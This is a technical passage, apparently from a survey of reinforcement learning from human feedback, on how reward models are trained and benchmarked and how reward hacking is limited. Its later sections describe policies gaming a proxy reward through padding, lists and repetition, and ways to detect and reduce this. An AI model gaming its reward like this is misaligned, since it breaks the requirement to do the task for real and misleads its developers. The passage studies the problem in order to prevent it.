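The loss on held-out pairs, called the validation loss, can reveal overfitting before accuracy does. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and the scores of the two responses differ by 0.5 in every pair. Its validation loss is 0.7 × 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.62. If further training widens every difference to 1.5, the model still ranks 70% correctly, but the loss rises to 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 1.70 = 0.65, because the model now prefers the wrong response by a larger margin in the other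 30%.

Wider differences also affect the policy. Tripling every score has the same effect as cutting the KL coefficient β to a third, so the policy can drift further from its starting point. (GRPO avoids this when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group.)

Ouyang and colleagues found that training InstructGPT's reward model for more than one epoch, or pass over the data, clearly worsened its validation loss. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

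The reward model could even overfit within a single epoch. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on the same response in up to eight separate updates. The team solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaging their losses. Validation accuracy and loss improved greatly. Training also took less compute, because the model processed nine responses per ranking instead of 72, two for each of the 36 pairs.

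A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, but it also contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 independent choices, because nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders. Comparisons from successive turns of one conversation share much of their text, so developers should probably keep those in the same training step too.

Other teams have also settled on one epoch. Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models for one epoch after longer training led to overfitting. NVIDIA tried longer schedules for the 72B reward model used for Nemotron-Cascade and got the best results from one epoch.

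In Gao and colleagues' experiment, though, training for four epochs didn't harm the gold reward, possibly because their labels contained no errors for the model to memorize. A higher validation loss also doesn't always mean a worse model. InstructGPT's supervised models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but training them for 16 epochs improved their reward scores and people's ratings of their answers. No comparable result supports training a reward model for that long, so one epoch is a sensible default. Developers who want to try more can save checkpoints regularly and keep the one with the lowest validation loss.

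### Do larger reward models overfit sooner?

A larger model can memorize more, so it might need more data or cleaner labels. Hou and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, and the SoliReward team suspected something similar when larger reward models improved results less than they expected, but none of them tested it directly. InstructGPT's 175B reward model was unstable, but that was a different problem, because it could still reach a lower validation loss than the 6B model.

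Meta trained reward models of different sizes on growing amounts of its weekly preference data. Larger models were generally more accurate for the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when the data ran out. NVIDIA trained reward models for one epoch on a single set of preference pairs, and their RewardBench scores also rose with size, from 92.0 at 7B parameters to 95.2 at 72B.

Meta's curves don't isolate the effect of the amount of data, however. Each new batch compared responses from the latest chat models, so later data also better matched what the reward model had to judge. Accuracy also depended on how clearly one reply was better. Meta's final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where they found one reply significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Many of the labels on those near-ties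 are little better than random, so a developer wants to keep the reward model from memorizing them.

A much larger experiment suggests that some apparent overfitting has another cause. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 1.5B to 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. The models saw each pair only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize the data.

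The effect of more data depended on the test. When one response contained a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or an off-topic answer, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On questions with a correct answer, the 72B model improved throughout, the 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5B model didn't improve on any. On tests of subjective preference, more data didn't lower the loss at any model size, and sometimes the loss rose.

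Style may explain part of a rise in loss that looks like overfitting. As the models grew and trained on more data, they relied less on length and formatting, but the crowdworkers and GPT-4 who labeled two of the subjective tests often favored longer or more elaborate answers. After an adjustment for style, the 72B model generally did better than the 7B one. The adjustment didn't explain why more data failed to help, and the team left that question open.

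The experiment also shows how a reward model's length bias can depend on the amount of data. Very early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. With further training, its accuracy stayed about the same on the pairs where people preferred the longer answer and slowly rose on the others. A reward model trained on a small dataset may therefore learn to favor longer answers without learning when people prefer shorter ones.

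### Better data or a larger model?

Votes on public forums are easy to collect, but their quality varies widely. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, the model scored 84.4 with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. When trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board, it scored 83.3, almost as high as with the full StackExchange sample.

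The team then used the large StackExchange run as a first stage and fine-tuned the models on three ordinary preference datasets. The table shows the 72B model's accuracy on two tests, adjusted for style.

| Fine-tuning pairs | Mathematics, without first stage | Mathematics, with | Code, without first stage | Code, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 69.3 |
| About 100,000 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
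| About 800,000 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 72.2 | 73.5 |

With the first stage, 7,000 pairs gave better results on both tests than 100,000 pairs without it. The benefit was usually smaller with more fine-tuning data. On another mathematics test, the largest dataset did slightly worse with the first stage than without. NVIDIA also tried starting its reward model from the 72B WorldPM checkpoint. This model learned faster at first, but an ordinary 72B model overtook it and finished at 95.2 on RewardBench, while the WorldPM version finished at 94.1. Forum data therefore seems most useful to developers who can afford only a few thousand labels of their own.

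Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, put more effort into selecting data. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked labels using search engines and other tools, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels collected so far. Where its predictions differed from the human labels or had low confidence, they looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data and had language models label them, with human-labeled examples in the prompt. In the second stage, they filtered the millions of remaining pairs with the trained reward models and used language models to settle many of the disagreements.

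They trained eight reward models of 0.6B to 8B parameters on the resulting data. The table compares the average scores of five of them and the best earlier open model on seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Average | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 85.2 | 61.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 90.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 93.4 | 75.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 93.7 | 78.2 |
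| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 96.4 | 84.1 |
| Best earlier open model, 70B | 73.8 | 95.1 | 76.5 |

The 1.7B model had a higher average score than the 70B model but scored lower on both versions of RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, it scored 65.8 for factuality, against 74.1 for the 70B model, so good data didn't fully make up for the smaller model's limited knowledge. The gap was much wider on questions with several equally good answers, at 48.7 against 86.2.

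Larger models still scored higher when trained on the same data. Within the Qwen3 family, the average score rose by 8.4 points from 0.6B to 8B, though each step up in size added less than the one before. The starting model mattered almost as much. The 8B model built on Llama scored 6.5 points higher than the 8B model built on Qwen3.

These results depended on selecting the preference pairs. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but a selected sample of about 290,000 was enough for an 8B model to outperform the best earlier 70B model. When the team also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, the Llama model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6, apparently because many of the original labels were the wrong way round.

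In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how much help annotators need. They started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and had the same people check three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
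| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first gain may not be real, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The gain from the full protocol is much larger than that. In a related test, filtering pairs with language models alone added only 0.1 points, and showing those models similar examples that people had carefully labeled added another 0.9. If the full protocol triples the cost of a label, a developer with a fixed budget may still do better with a third as many pairs, though the experiment didn't compare equal budgets.

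Training a small reward model on this much data can take more compute than training a much larger one on less data. Assuming 1,000 tokens per response, one epoch on 26 million pairs takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations for an 8B model, roughly 35 times as many as NVIDIA needed to train a 72B model on 82,000 pairs. The 8B model then uses a ninth as much compute to score each response, so it saves compute overall only if the developer scores a very large number of responses.

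## Testing a reward model before it trains a policy

Developers usually compare reward models by static accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred response the higher score on a fixed test set. Scoring a few thousand responses takes far less compute than a reinforcement learning run. But static accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a reward model that scores the preferred response 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 higher.

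Wrong labels lower a reward model's measured accuracy and make differences between models look smaller. If a reward model picks the better response 90% of the time, but one label in six is wrong (the rate estimated above for InstructGPT's data), the model agrees with the labels only 77% of the time. A perfect model would agree with them 83% of the time. The developer therefore measures a gap of less than seven points between the two models, when the real gap is ten.

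### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reward models can reach at most 60% to 70% accuracy on older preference test sets, because annotators disagree so often. The benchmark therefore consists mainly of pairs in which one response is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. The prompts are split into four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), which includes trick questions, Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). A fifth section, made up of older preference data, counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score.

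RewardBench is now close to saturation. The best open model scored 89.0 in 2024, and Skywork's 8B model has since reached 96.4. The Chat subset was nearly saturated from the start, with several models above 97%, partly because many of its pairs compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. In five of the six domains, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. This format alone lowers scores, because a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would get all three comparisons right only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

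The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether the reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If red scores 2.0, blue 1.6 and brown 0.5, the gap is 1.1 and the spread is 0.4, so the model meets both conditions.

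| Domain | Prompts | Highest score in the paper's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.9 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 90.6 |

Scores on Focus and Safety have little room to improve, while those on precise instruction following have the most. The highest average was 84.1, again from Skywork's 8B model. The newest models in the ranking date from mid-2025, so current ones may well do better. The average weights each domain equally, and a score near 50% on the 160 instruction-following prompts has a standard error of about four points. Averages from different papers may also cover different questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties because its judges must pick a single best answer.

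Neither RewardBench nor RewardBench 2 tests conversation much. The only multi-turn data in RewardBench comes from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, one of four datasets in the half-weighted section, so this data determines only about 3% of the final score (0.5/4.5 × 1/4). None of RewardBench 2's six domains is about conversation. TurnWise covers conversation but tests policies rather than reward models, so a developer who cares about conversation needs a separate test set.

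### How a correct ranking can give a weak signal

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which accuracy does not measure. For a given prompt, reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's responses. It is low when the likely responses all get nearly the same score, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

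Suppose a policy gives three responses, A, B and C, a probability of one third each, and A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Both have an accuracy of 100%. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Policy gradient training changes each number by

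step size × probability × (score − average score).

With a step size of 1, the first model raises A's number by 0.33 and lowers C's by the same amount, while the second changes each by only 0.033.

| Response | Score, spread | Probability after one step | Score, bunched | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 44.8% | 0.1 | 34.5% |
| B | 0.0 | 32.1% | 0.0 | 33.3% |
| C | −1.0 | 23.0% | −0.1 | 32.2% |

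If the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the average true reward rises by 0.22 with the first model and by 0.022 with the second.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. The time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. This limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

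They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one very good response much higher than everything else, and the policy soon learns to produce it. This proof covers only policies with a separate number for each response, and all the proofs assume exact gradients, which real training estimates from samples.

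In the three-response example, multiplying the second model's scores by ten would remove the problem. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. A group that scores 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 gets the same advantages (1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41) as one that scores 2, 1, 1 and 0. But if the first four responses are equally good, GRPO trains the policy on meaningless differences as strongly as it would on real ones. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses the term oversensitivity for giving different scores to equally good answers, and tests for it with the Ties questions. A useful reward model scores good responses well above bad ones and gives similar scores to responses of equal quality.

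### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

A reward model can use its full range of scores and still bunch the responses that one particular policy writes. Take two reward models that both rank A above B and B above C:

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.0 |

For a weak policy that writes B half the time and C half the time, the reward variance is 0.90 under model 1 and 0.0025 under model 2. For a stronger policy that splits evenly between A and B, it is 0.0025 under model 1 and 0.90 under model 2. Model 1 is therefore better for moving the weak policy away from C, and model 2 is better for moving the stronger policy toward A. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can't show that the better model depends on the policy being trained.

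Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. They trained policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and which reward model raised the true reward the most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as well.

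In another experiment, they trained five reward models for a 2.8B policy, each on a different mix of preference pairs from the policy itself and from an existing dataset. A separate reward model supplied the true reward. They also altered that model's scores to make a sixth reward model, which ranked responses perfectly but gave them scores that were close together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
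|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, bunched | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The model with bunched scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a model's scores and −0.51 with its accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

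These correlations come from very few reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences them. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The last column shows that a developer who chose among the five by accuracy on the existing dataset would have picked the one least accurate on the policy's responses.

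### More accurate reward models, weaker policies

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points, which gave a range of 64% to 77% for factuality, for example. On all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

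The team suggested that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but did not test this. Greater variation in the rewards could be another reason, and it fits the results for relevance and completeness. On factuality, however, scores from the reward model that trained the best policy varied less than those from the most accurate one. The evaluation is also weak, because the team measured the policies with three other reward models that were 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the most accurate ones used for training. The study used only one dataset and one reward model architecture, so it supports the claim that the most accurate checkpoint isn't always best more strongly than the claim that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

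Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the link more systematically in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten 8B reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from training a policy against the proxy by the gain from training against the gold model itself. If those gains were 1.5 and 2.0, for example, the policy trained against the proxy would achieve 75% of the possible improvement.

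The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench prompts and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, and random label flips are simpler errors than a consistent bias toward long answers, so the correlation may be weaker for real reward models. It may disappear among the best ones, where *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

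Wen and colleagues also replaced the test responses with ones from the policy they were training. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, to 0.64. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' results, but the two studies varied their reward models in different ways. Wen and colleagues flipped training labels, which probably makes a reward model worse on responses from any source, so the choice of test responses matters less. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different kinds of responses, so accuracy could rise on one kind while falling on the other.

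The creative writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues gives two more examples. They saved a 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps during its training and used the saved versions to train policies. The judge agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. The comparison is small, and another run might order two neighboring checkpoints differently.

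Stronger evidence is that an answer-only judge trained a better policy than a more accurate reasoning judge in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy, at 0.6B. Across all eight settings, the answer-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, so the gold judge would prefer their policies' stories about 67% of the time. In five settings, the lead was larger than chance variation in the matches could explain. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

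Reward variance, as Razin and colleagues define it, can't explain this, because online DPO used only the judge's choice, not the strength of its preference. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the harm.

### What accuracy does predict

Low accuracy is still a reliable warning that a reward model will train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues also trained a policy with an off-the-shelf 4B answer-only judge, which was much less accurate than the trained version. With both policies at their peaks, the gold judge would prefer stories from the trained judge's policy to those from the off-the-shelf judge's policy about 94% of the time.

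Malik and colleagues found the same in a broader test. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from an 8B model on seven benchmarks, and the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train the same 8B model with PPO. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all led to about the same result, close to that of DPO, which raised the average from 54.1 to 60.3.

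Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They had started from a different version of Llama 3.1 8B than the policy, or had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. This somewhat supports Meta's practice of starting the reward model from the chat model's checkpoint. But a shared origin can't be essential, because Dou and colleagues improved policies from three model families with the same set of reward models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the finished one.

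Even for best-of-n, a correlation of 0.87 describes a trend and doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates that with K candidate models, a correlation of r rules out choosing the worst one only if 1 − r² is less than about 2.92/K. For 113 candidates, r would have to be above 0.987, because a disastrous error about two of so many models hardly changes the correlation. This is a worst-case limit, and such an error may be very unlikely in practice.

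Better test design can make accuracy much more informative. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 test designs on mathematics problems, using 14 public reward models. It measured overoptimization under best-of-n as the area between the proxy and true reward curves, divided by the area under the true reward curve. This took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so a test that predicts overoptimization with less computation would be valuable. The table gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimization that each test explained for a 7B policy.

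| Correct responses | Wrong responses | What counts as success | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | Correct one scores higher | 0.032 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Correct one scores higher | 0.820 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three styles of one response | Correct one scores highest | 0.214 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | Correct one scores highest | 0.915 |
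| Three from random models | Three from random models | All correct ones score above all wrong ones | 0.943 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Share of the nine pairs in the right order | 0.892 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics questions, which had almost no predictive value. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well or badly because of length alone. Rewriting the human solutions and drawing the wrong answers from many models fixed most of the problem. Adding more wrong answers helped more, but only if they came from different models.

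The benchmark design that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n differed from the one that best predicted PPO results. One design had an r² of almost 0.9 for overoptimization but only 0.74 for PPO results, for which the best design exceeded 0.83. Scoring the share of pairs ranked in the right order worked better for PPO than requiring every correct response to beat every wrong one. Kim and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't tune a benchmark too closely to one measure of overoptimization. They chose the best of 16 designs after seeing results for only 14 reward models, so the highest figures are probably somewhat too high.

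### A test procedure

These results suggest testing in order of cost and rejecting weak candidates early.

1. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs, with whole conversations assigned to either training or testing, and report it separately for early and late turns. To compare two reward models, count only the pairs where one is right and the other wrong. If there are 120 such pairs among 1,000 and one model wins 75 of them, it leads by three points, and chance would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time if the pairs are independent. This is also the place to check the number of epochs, because eight of Malik and colleagues' 18 best reward models had trained for two.

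2. Collect new pairs from the actual policy, on the prompts it will train on. In conversations, the policy should write the earlier turns too. Sample several responses per prompt and include some very good ones, because Wen and colleagues found that comparisons between top and middling responses best predicted PPO results. A reward model that does well in step 1 and badly here needs more data from the policy.

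3. Check for length and style bias. Calculate accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Then reword responses without changing their meaning and see how often the reward model changes its choice. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained reward models to withstand such changes, and the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with those from an ordinary reward model.

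4. Measure the score spread. Have the policy write eight responses to each of several hundred prompts, and compare the standard deviation within each prompt with the standard deviation for responses from many different models. If the first is 0.2 and the second is 1.5, the reward model barely separates what this policy writes. Also check the gaps between responses that people call equally good, which should be smaller than the gaps between good and bad ones.

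5. Run best-of-n at several values of n and have an independent judge, preferably from another model family, compare the winners. People should read some of them as well. With 16 samples, the winner ranks on average at the 94th percentile of the policy's responses by score, and with 100 at the 99th. If labelers find that the top 1% by score are worse than the top 5%, drawing 100 samples will probably lower quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for limiting n, using a labeled audit set to estimate how true quality changes with score rank. Best-of-n can't replace step 4, because it depends only on the ranking and works just as well when the scores are bunched.

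6. Train the real policy briefly against the two or three best candidates, with the same algorithm and settings planned for the full run. Save the policy at regular intervals and have the independent judge compare versions at similar KL divergence. A very short run favors reward models with a wide spread. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, some of them beat even the true reward for the first couple of passes, but with longer training their gains leveled off sooner. The order can also change late in training. Raychev and colleagues' trained 4B reasoning judge led to a higher peak than the off-the-shelf version, but by step 460 its policy had fallen behind, so the finalists should run until the judge's ratings stop rising.

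## Limiting reward hacking while the policy trains

A reward model can do well in every test and still fail during training, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of responses that nobody has compared. Developers can watch for these failures, make training less sensitive to the reward model's errors, or pause training to collect new comparisons.

### Signs of reward hacking

The clearest sign of reward hacking is that the proxy reward keeps rising after an independent judge has stopped finding improvement. As in the short trial runs, the judge can compare answers from saved versions of the policy with answers from the starting policy.

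The judge should not have been trained on the reward model's training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used two judges: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on it. PaLM 2's comparisons revealed more reward hacking. Bai and colleagues regard crowdworkers' comparisons of saved versions of the policy as the rigorous test, but these comparisons are slow and expensive.

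Other signs of reward hacking can be detected from the text of the responses alone. Length is the easiest to measure, and the preference data gives a baseline. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization runs, the average summary doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong. Format can change too. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data contained lists, compared with about 50% of responses after training.

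Repetition within a response is also easy to measure, for example as the share of responses that repeat an eight-word phrase. Coste and colleagues published an example in which an overoptimized policy, asked about the nearest airport to Seattle, repeatedly called the airport a major hub.

Repetition across responses is harder to notice because each response may read well by itself. A developer can count the different opening sentences in answers to 100 prompts, or track the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible words. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF tends to reduce entropy. Some reduction is normal, since training is meant to make worse responses less likely.

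The following readings are invented for illustration. The judge compares answers to 500 prompts with the starting policy's answers.

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Judge's win rate | 50% | 61% | 64% | 60% |
| Average length in words | 210 | 230 | 270 | 390 |
| Responses that repeat an eight-word phrase | 2% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
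| Different opening sentences per 100 prompts | 96 | 93 | 85 | 52 |

The drop in win rate from 64% to 60% could be due to chance, because the difference has a standard error of about three points. But the proxy reward predicted a further improvement, and all three text measures worsened sharply over the same 200 steps. The developer should go back to the version from step 400 and stop training against this reward model. If the win rate had reached 70% at step 600, longer answers alone would not have been a reason to stop.

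### Ensembles and how to combine their scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine k scores:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- Worst case: the lowest of the k scores
- Variance-penalized: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models score a plain answer and a padded one, and one of the five greatly overrates padding.

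| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Padded | 2.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The mean gives the padded answer the higher score, so a policy can still exploit a single faulty member. The other two rules give the plain answer the higher score. The worst-case rule has no setting to tune, but it can limit how much the policy improves, because a good response gets a low score if even one member scores it too low.

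The worst-case rule also needs scores with a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Coste and colleagues trained five 44M reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and used them as an ensemble to train a 1.4B policy. The table shows how often the gold model scored answers obtained with the ensemble above those obtained with a single reward model. The PPO runs included a KL penalty.

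| Rule | Best-of-n, clean labels | Best-of-n, 25% flipped | PPO, clean labels | PPO, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Worst case | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Variance-penalized | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |

Under best-of-n, the gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were flipped. The win rates, which don't depend on where the gold score's zero lies, show a smaller improvement. With flipped labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimization under best-of-n, but the worst-case and variance-penalized rules did not. Under PPO without a KL penalty, those two rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

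Ensembles also helped when each member was almost as large as the policy. With five 1.3B reward models and flipped labels, the variance-penalized rule won 63.1% of comparisons under PPO and 73.8% under best-of-n. Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

Among the 44M reward models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. A developer therefore couldn't have used validation loss to pick a single good seed instead of using an ensemble.

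### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220M to 3B parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Reward models of the same size trained for the same task had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. That diversity made the ensemble stronger. In best-of-n with 3B reward models, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with one whose members had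 different pretraining.

Neither kind of ensemble prevented the longer summaries or the rise in lists, because all the members rewarded them. Disagreement among members is a useful warning for responses similar to those the models trained on. Far from those responses, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and the variance penalty then has no effect.

The labels may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the same gold model that judged the results and added random errors, so their experiment couldn't include a bias that people share.

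Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this limit. Each ensemble member's score is the true reward, plus a bias that all members share, plus an error of its own. If the separate errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the average error to 0.27, and averaging 20 reduces it to 0.13, but a shared bias of 0.5 stays at 0.5. As the number of models k grows, the policy therefore approaches the one that the true reward plus the shared bias would produce, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

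Their analysis also explains why reward errors do more harm when the KL penalty is weak. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Overestimating a response's reward by 0.5 therefore inflates its odds about 2.7 times when β is 0.5, but 148 times when β is 0.1. Averaging five reward models with independent errors of that size would typically reduce the factor of 148 to about nine. The theorem assumes that training finds the optimal policy, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. They did not test ensembles in experiments.

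### Several small reward models or one large one

An ensemble of scalar reward models needs compute and memory in proportion to its total number of parameters. Five 8B models need 56% as much as one 72B model, and nine need the same amount. The small models can run in parallel on separate processors. With PPO, the critic can also be smaller, because it can start from a single member of the ensemble.

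Coste and colleagues argued that an ensemble takes less compute than a larger reward model because the larger one needs a larger pretrained model to start from. That argument is weaker when developers can download a pretrained 72B model. Pretraining several models to make an ensemble more diverse would take far more compute than fine-tuning one large model. Members from different open model families might provide similar diversity, though Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test this.

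In one experiment, a single reward model usually did better than three smaller ones of comparable total size. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that three small reward models with a variance penalty led to worse policies on all four summarization tests. For a 2.8B policy, the win rate against human-written summaries was 38% with the ensemble and 64% with the single model. The ensemble did better than the single model on two tests with general instructions, but it barely changed the starting policy's win rate. Some of these results come from one run, so they are only moderate evidence for spending a fixed budget on one larger model.

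### Stabilizing training with a small reward model

At NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues used three techniques to delay the early collapse of training with their 7B reward model.

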